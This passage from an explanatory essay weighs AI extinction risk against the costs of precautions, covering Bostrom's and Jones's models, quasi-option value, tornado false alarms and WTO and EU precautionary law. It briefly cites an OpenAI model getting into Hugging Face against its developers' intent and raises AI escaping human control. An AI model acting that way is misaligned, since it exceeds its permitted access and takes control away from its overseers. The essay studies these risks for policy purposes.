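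The assumed death rate makes short delays look more deadly than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model's rate is three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. With eight billion people alive, a one-year delay that reduced the risk from 10 to 9 percent would save 80 million lives on average. That is more than the 62 million people who would die during the year, so waiting would be worthwhile after all. The gap between the two rates matters less for delays of several decades.

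In the more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for months or a few years before full release. If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on the results. A medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

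Bostrom does not treat this as a policy recommendation, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, a temporary ban might become permanent, or enforcement might require an oppressive government. In an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

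Critics think the comparison with surgery will mislead people anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the conclusion accelerationist and points out that Bostrom still believes superintelligence could plausibly cause extinction. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper's confident phrasing makes it easy to miss the unusual assumption its conclusion rests on. The title does indicate that the paper considers only existing people, but nothing in the comparison does.

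### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examines a similar gamble in which the main prize is wealth. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. In this model, people should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because growth is ten times the yearly risk.

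How soon they reach that point depends on how much people value extra consumption. If every doubling adds the same amount to their well-being, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption would have risen by 57 percent and the total risk would be 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, they should not use the AI at all.

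A second model has a single risk of extinction when people first adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting:

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | 10% annual growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% annual growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
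| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, well-being has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth would justify little more risk than fast growth would. Longer life would justify far more risk. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are both measured in lives, so the benefit doesn't lose value as extra consumption does.

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent should therefore refuse the gamble in the lower two rows if AI only makes people richer, but accept it if AI also halves the death rate. Much of the case for accepting a high risk depends on medical progress, which nobody can guarantee. The case also depends on whether safer, more specialised AI could bring the same progress, a possibility the model does not include.

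Jones does not claim to show whether people should shut down AI. The risks of 1 and 2 percent a year are made up, and the model leaves out safety research that could lower them. It also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse because nobody would be left to recover.

### Future people and consent

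Bostrom's calculations count only people who are alive now. If we also count future people, and humanity could last another million years with eight billion people alive at any time, extinction would mean losing 8 quadrillion years of life. The 62 million people who died during a one-year delay would lose up to 1,400 years each, or 87 billion years in total. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by just 1 in 90,000. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even a very long delay could be justified if it made extinction less likely.

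Counting future people does not always favour caution. In Jones's model, giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only brings wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

This surprising result comes from treating the decision as now or never. If people can wait, a delay only postpones longer lives for future generations, whereas extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk cannot fall any further. Tom Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause, and with corrected code released in 2025, some pause was the best choice under certain assumptions.

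Neither model accounts for consent. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation because the patient has agreed to it, and another patient with the same illness may refuse. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and the healthy. A 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years could reasonably reject a risk that an 80-year-old would accept. A company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for both of them, like a surgeon who operates on a whole ward because the average patient would benefit.

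## Which actions a disputed warning can justify

Bostrom and Jones compare launching a dangerous technology with delaying it or giving it up, but a government can also choose a much milder response. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out when the European Union should act on uncertain dangers. According to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, the Commission's options ran from a research project or a recommendation to a binding law, and it accepted that doing nothing may sometimes be right. Anyone who argues that a warning about AI justifies action therefore needs to specify the action.

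### Six steps and their thresholds

The table below lists possible precautions from cheapest to most expensive. All the costs and effects are invented. The loss is the death of eight billion people, valued as before at $80 quadrillion. The last two costs assume that AI would otherwise bring cures that prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the total. At $10 million per life, each year of delay costs $60 trillion.

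| Step | Example | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Fund research into the danger | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 80,000 |
| Monitor | Test new systems and track incidents | $10 billion | 0.5% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Require reports | Make companies disclose risks and pay for audits | $50 billion | 1% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Prepare | Build backup systems and emergency stocks | $500 billion | 1% | 1 in 1,600 |
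| Slow down | Delay the most capable systems by one year | $60 trillion | 10% | 1 in 133 |
| Stop | Halt development for 20 years | $1,200 trillion | 50% | 3 in 100 |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should support the first three steps and oppose the rest. Someone who puts it at 1 percent should support everything except a halt. Even Vasco Grilo, who guessed 1 in 10 million, could support research with the effect shown here if it cost less than $8 million.

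For the earlier panel of ten, the two methods of pooling expert opinions gave about 5 percent and 0.2 percent. Both figures are high enough to justify research, testing, audits and preparation. People who disagree about pooling can therefore agree on those four steps while they keep arguing about whether to slow down or stop.

The thresholds for slowing down and stopping depend heavily on the benefits AI would have provided. If its cures would save 30 million lives a year instead of 6 million, those thresholds rise to 3.75 and 15 percent, while the first four thresholds stay the same. They also depend on how well the precaution works. If so many countries ignored a halt that it removed only 2 percent of the risk, it would be justified only at a credence above 75 percent.

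A step can pass its threshold and still be a worse choice than another step. At a credence of 3.2 percent, a 20-year halt would save, on average, $80 trillion more than it cost, but the one-year slowdown would save $196 trillion more. The halt is better than the slowdown only at credences above about 3.6 percent. The estimate of each step's benefit should also include only the risk that remains after the cheaper steps.

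Gowers supports investigation, though he has not settled on a probability. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That cut would be 2 percent of a 5 percent risk, which is 20 times the share the table assumes for research. He adds that Jacob Tsimerman, who recruited him, admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could, especially in the short term.

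### The value of waiting

The table omits another benefit of research. Its findings can change later decisions, but only if people have not already done something they cannot undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point formally in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with the example of a forest. A government that clears the forest for farming now cannot preserve it later, but one that keeps it can still clear it next year, after learning more about what the forest is worth. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of being able to decide later with better information.

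The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to allow a new technology. Suppose nobody can withdraw the technology once it is in use. It has a 95 percent chance of being safe and worth 100 points, and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. Waiting a year means losing 10 points of benefit, but research during that year will show for certain whether the technology is safe.

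| Choice | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then launch only if safe | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |

A government that considered only the first two choices would launch now. Waiting is better by 40.5 points, which is the quasi-option value. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because it comes from comparing ordinary averages.

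Research is seldom so reliable. If it had only a 50 percent chance of exposing a dangerous technology, waiting would be worth 60.5 points, still better than launching now. The two options would be equal at a 19 percent chance. If the research had no chance of revealing anything, waiting would be worth 35.5 points, and the government would have lost a year of benefits. As the OECD chapter notes, delay gains nothing if people's ignorance cannot be resolved.

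Delay can also do more harm than good. With perfect research, waiting is worthwhile as long as it loses less than about 53 of the 100 points. With research that catches half of the dangerous technologies, the limit is about 26 points. The deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible, so a government cannot assume that waiting keeps every option open.

Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people then weigh against its costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be justified (original paper quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). The reduction may not be large. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

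In a debate about AI, "wait and see" can mean that a company delays releasing a system or, conversely, that a government delays regulating it. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to delay, but warming may also be irreversible, which is a reason not to. For AI, a government can usually repeal a reporting rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but it may be unable to recall a system that has escaped human control. The value of waiting therefore supports reporting rules and temporary delays more strongly than a permanent ban, or a temporary one that governments would find hard to lift.

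### Whether the answers will come in time

The calculation assumes that useful evidence will arrive before the irreversible choice. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that it will. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and says that people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He uses the figure, which he does not claim is precise, to convey that several basic debates about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to remain so until it is too late to change course. He concludes that it is time to pause AI development.

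Part of this argument has good support. The adversarial collaboration found no question about events before 2030 that would do much to settle the dispute, so a government that postponed every precaution until the experts agreed would probably wait a very long time.

The figure of 50 percent is harder to defend, because unresolved debates do not by themselves make disaster as likely as not. Irving writes that survival depends on AI's abilities, its motivations and what people do. If a catastrophe required all three to go wrong, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, the overall chance would be 12.5 percent. For the overall chance to reach 50 percent, each would need about a 79 percent chance of going wrong. But even 12.5 percent is well above every threshold in the table of six steps, so Irving's conclusion could still hold with a much lower estimate if a pause worked as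 well as the table assumes.

At Irving's credence of 50 percent, launching now in the two-period example would be worth −450 points on average, so the government should refuse even if it expected to learn nothing. Waiting would then be valuable because it might allow a safe launch later, but the research would have to be much better than in the 5 percent case. There, a 19 percent chance of exposing a dangerous technology was enough to justify waiting. At a 50 percent risk, that chance would have to be above 91 percent before a clean result could justify a launch. A pause that began because of a high credence could last a long time, so people who support one should say what evidence would end it.

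Reed's summary of an interview with Irving suggests that this evidence would concern the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. Irving thinks companies' plans for aligning their systems might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence they would keep working through that transition. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though it could take 10 to 20. He wants to slow development now and pursue a much broader range of theoretical and experimental research on alignment.

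People can gather the evidence during a pause only if they can study the consequences of a development without going ahead with it. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning* and distinguish it from *dependent learning*, in which only the development itself provides the information. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone clearing it, but a company usually has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains oil. Arrow and Fisher's result holds for independent learning. If people can learn only by developing, the case for at least some development becomes stronger.

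AI research probably involves both kinds of learning. Mathematicians can work on theories of alignment during a pause, and engineers can test existing systems. Bostrom, by contrast, assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. Fisher and Hanemann say the practical question in such cases is how much development it takes to get the information. If researchers could discover most of the danger by studying slightly more capable systems, it makes sense to build them carefully and stop to test each one. But the information would come too late, as Irving fears, if they could get it only from a full superintelligence. Nobody knows which is true, but governments can still pay for research that doesn't require new systems.

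In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) asks governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Such a ban is narrower than a halt to all AI development and could cost much less. If ordinary AI could still deliver two-thirds of the cures, the cost of a 20-year halt in the table would fall to $400 trillion and its threshold would fall from 3 to 1 percent. But before anyone had built a superintelligent system, a government would have to define superintelligence clearly enough to tell which systems the ban covered.

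### What repeated false alarms cost

A false alarm can also do harm by making people less likely to respond to the next warning. Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence because the American weather service issues so many of them and about three in four are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, allowing for strength and other differences between tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms, a measure of how much that share varied between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

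A tornado forecaster who waits for clearer evidence raises fewer false alarms but gives people less notice and misses more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice had effects of about the same size on casualties, so the weather service probably could not have reduced casualties by issuing either more or fewer warnings. Only better forecasting could both reduce false alarms and give people more notice. A system in which most warnings are false can therefore be close to the best available.

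Black and Ashley note in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and had no direct evidence that false alarms made people trust warnings less. Researchers who asked people what they did after a warning have reached conflicting results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a warning. They found that a county's actual share of false alarms predicted whether people took shelter, but not how common people thought false alarms were, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have changed their behaviour.

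Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual share of false alarms and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may lead to deaths, but they do not suggest that people simply stop listening to warnings.

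Warnings about AI differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the problem better or worse. A tornado warning expires within hours, so everyone can see whether it was false. If someone gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing extinction within a decade, a year without catastrophe doesn't make the warning false, but the public may treat it as a false alarm. Black and Ashley describe a similar pattern in earlier work by Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornado warnings saved the most lives when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead. With much more notice, more people died than with no warning, possibly because they decided the danger had passed. People who warn about AI are asking the public to stay concerned for years.

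Governments can include lost trust in the cost of a precaution. Suppose an unnecessary precaution against AI would make governments 10 percentage points less likely to respond to the next pandemic warning, which has a 20 percent chance of being real. If it is real, responding would save 5 million lives, worth $50 trillion. The expected cost of the lost trust is then 10 percent of 20 percent of $50 trillion, or $1 trillion. This would add little to the $60 trillion cost of slowing AI down for a year, but it would be 20 times the direct cost of the reporting rules and would raise their threshold from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 760.

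Reporting rules are unlikely to damage trust that much, because most people would hardly notice them. Governments can preserve trust by introducing modest precautions without announcing an emergency, as India did with its extra checks on all flights.

### How trade law treats minority science

Courts have had to decide when a government may rely on scientists who disagree with most of their colleagues. The best-known case, *EC–Hormones*, began when the European Communities, later part of the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require members to base food safety measures on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998.

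Several parts of the ruling favoured governments that want to act on a disputed danger. The Appellate Body decided that:

- A government does not have to show that a risk exceeds some minimum size.
- The risk assessment can include minority views as well as the mainstream one.
- A responsible government may sometimes act on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially if the danger is life-threatening and imminent.
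- An assessment can cover dangers in the real world as well as those that scientists can measure in a laboratory.

Europe still lost. Most of the studies it cited had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but had not examined the residues left in meat. There was almost no evidence about one hormone, MGA. The Appellate Body also held that Europe could not rely merely on the uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove something completely safe.

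One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated that of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 cancers among the 371 million people in the EU. Lucier was speaking only of women, so the figure should have been about half that. But he had not studied hormone residues in meat himself, and the Appellate Body decided that his single opinion could not outweigh the studies that had examined them.

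The dispute returned ten years later in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008). The WTO Appellate Body said that a minority view must have enough scientific and methodological rigour to count as reputable science, but does not need wide acceptance among scientists. It also said that a WTO panel should check that the government's reasoning is coherent and that the evidence supports the measure, not decide which scientists are right.

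According to a WTO news item (2008), the European side welcomed the ruling, saying it would help governments protect health when the science is uncertain or controversial, although European exports still faced sanctions from the United States and Canada. *Continued Suspension* left open how closely judges should examine a government's science. *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef*, an article on this and a later case about apples, argues that the Appellate Body never gave a clear reason for its approach and that the strictness of the review should depend on the kind of risk.

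### The European tests

Under EU law, the measure should also suit the danger. The Commission's 2000 communication says that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the level of protection a society has chosen, consistent with earlier measures and non-discriminatory. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. A European Commission press release (2000) adds that a measure should last only while the evidence is incomplete or inconclusive and society considers the risk too high to accept.

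The communication also allows governments to make a producer show that a product is safe. But EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, says they must decide this case by case and cannot demand it of every new product. This rule is much more limited than the Wingspread version of the principle.

In 2002 a European court applied similar ideas in a case brought by Pfizer. The company made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. European governments had banned this use because bacteria might develop resistance and pass it to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. The court held that governments need not wait for proof of harm but cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk. It upheld the ban because the governments had other scientific evidence and had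 explained why they did not follow the committee's advice.

### Whether AI warnings would pass

None of these decisions governs AI, but they offer a way to judge whether a warning is good enough to act on. Warnings about AI would easily meet the requirement for qualified and respected sources, since Hinton, Bengio and Irving have all issued them. The lack of a reliable p(doom) would not matter much, because *EC–Hormones* requires no minimum probability.

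Surveys would be weaker evidence. A researcher who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction without having studied the subject is like Dr Lucier, who estimated a risk he had not investigated. A thousand such answers would show that concern is widespread, but would not supply the missing studies. General arguments about superintelligence are like the general cancer studies, which were relevant but did not address the product Europe had banned.

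Evidence from real systems is more specific. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face did something its developers had meant to prevent. Poor security made this possible, but the incident would still be relevant, because *EC–Hormones* allows a risk assessment to consider people's mistakes and misuse, such as farmers giving cattle too much of a hormone. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Someone who wanted to ban those models would face the same problem as the European Communities, whose own evidence mostly went against their ban.

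The tests therefore support some of the six steps much better than others. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk are a specific reason to require better testing of AI systems, independent audits and incident reports. These measures are proportionate, and governments can drop them if they prove unnecessary. A one-year pause on much more capable systems is less clearly justified. Its supporters would need to explain how the evidence from current systems bears on future ones, and what they expected to learn during the year. A permanent ban would probably fail the tests because it leaves no room for new evidence.

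However, these tests suit products that already exist. Scientists could have measured hormone residues in meat, but nobody can examine a superintelligence before someone builds one. Requiring specific evidence about such a system could guarantee that governments act too late, as Irving complains. The Pfizer judgment partly answers this complaint because it allowed governments to act before anyone had proved harm to people. A court could accept test results showing that dangerous abilities are growing, along with a plausible account of where the growth leads, without requiring evidence from the finished system.

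### What governments had done by December 2026

Most recent government measures ask companies to monitor their systems or report on them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know the standards.

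Illinois's SB 315 is a clear example of requiring reports. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. But if superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, as Irving thinks, there may be time for only one or two audits before it does.

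The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security combines monitoring with limited reporting. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

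On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His appeal does not commit anyone to a particular step, and the framework could include anything from shared testing to a joint pause.

None of these four measures slows or stops AI development. With the illustrative costs above, audits and reports would be worthwhile for a government that put the risk at just 1 in 16,000. Officials may prefer these measures to a slowdown because they expect other countries to carry on without them, rather than because they think the risk is too low. If others would carry on, the threshold is higher for a country that slows down alone, as it is for a single company. An agreement of the kind Guterres wants could bring the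 threshold back down, but only if it covered the countries that build the most capable systems and let each check that the others were complying.
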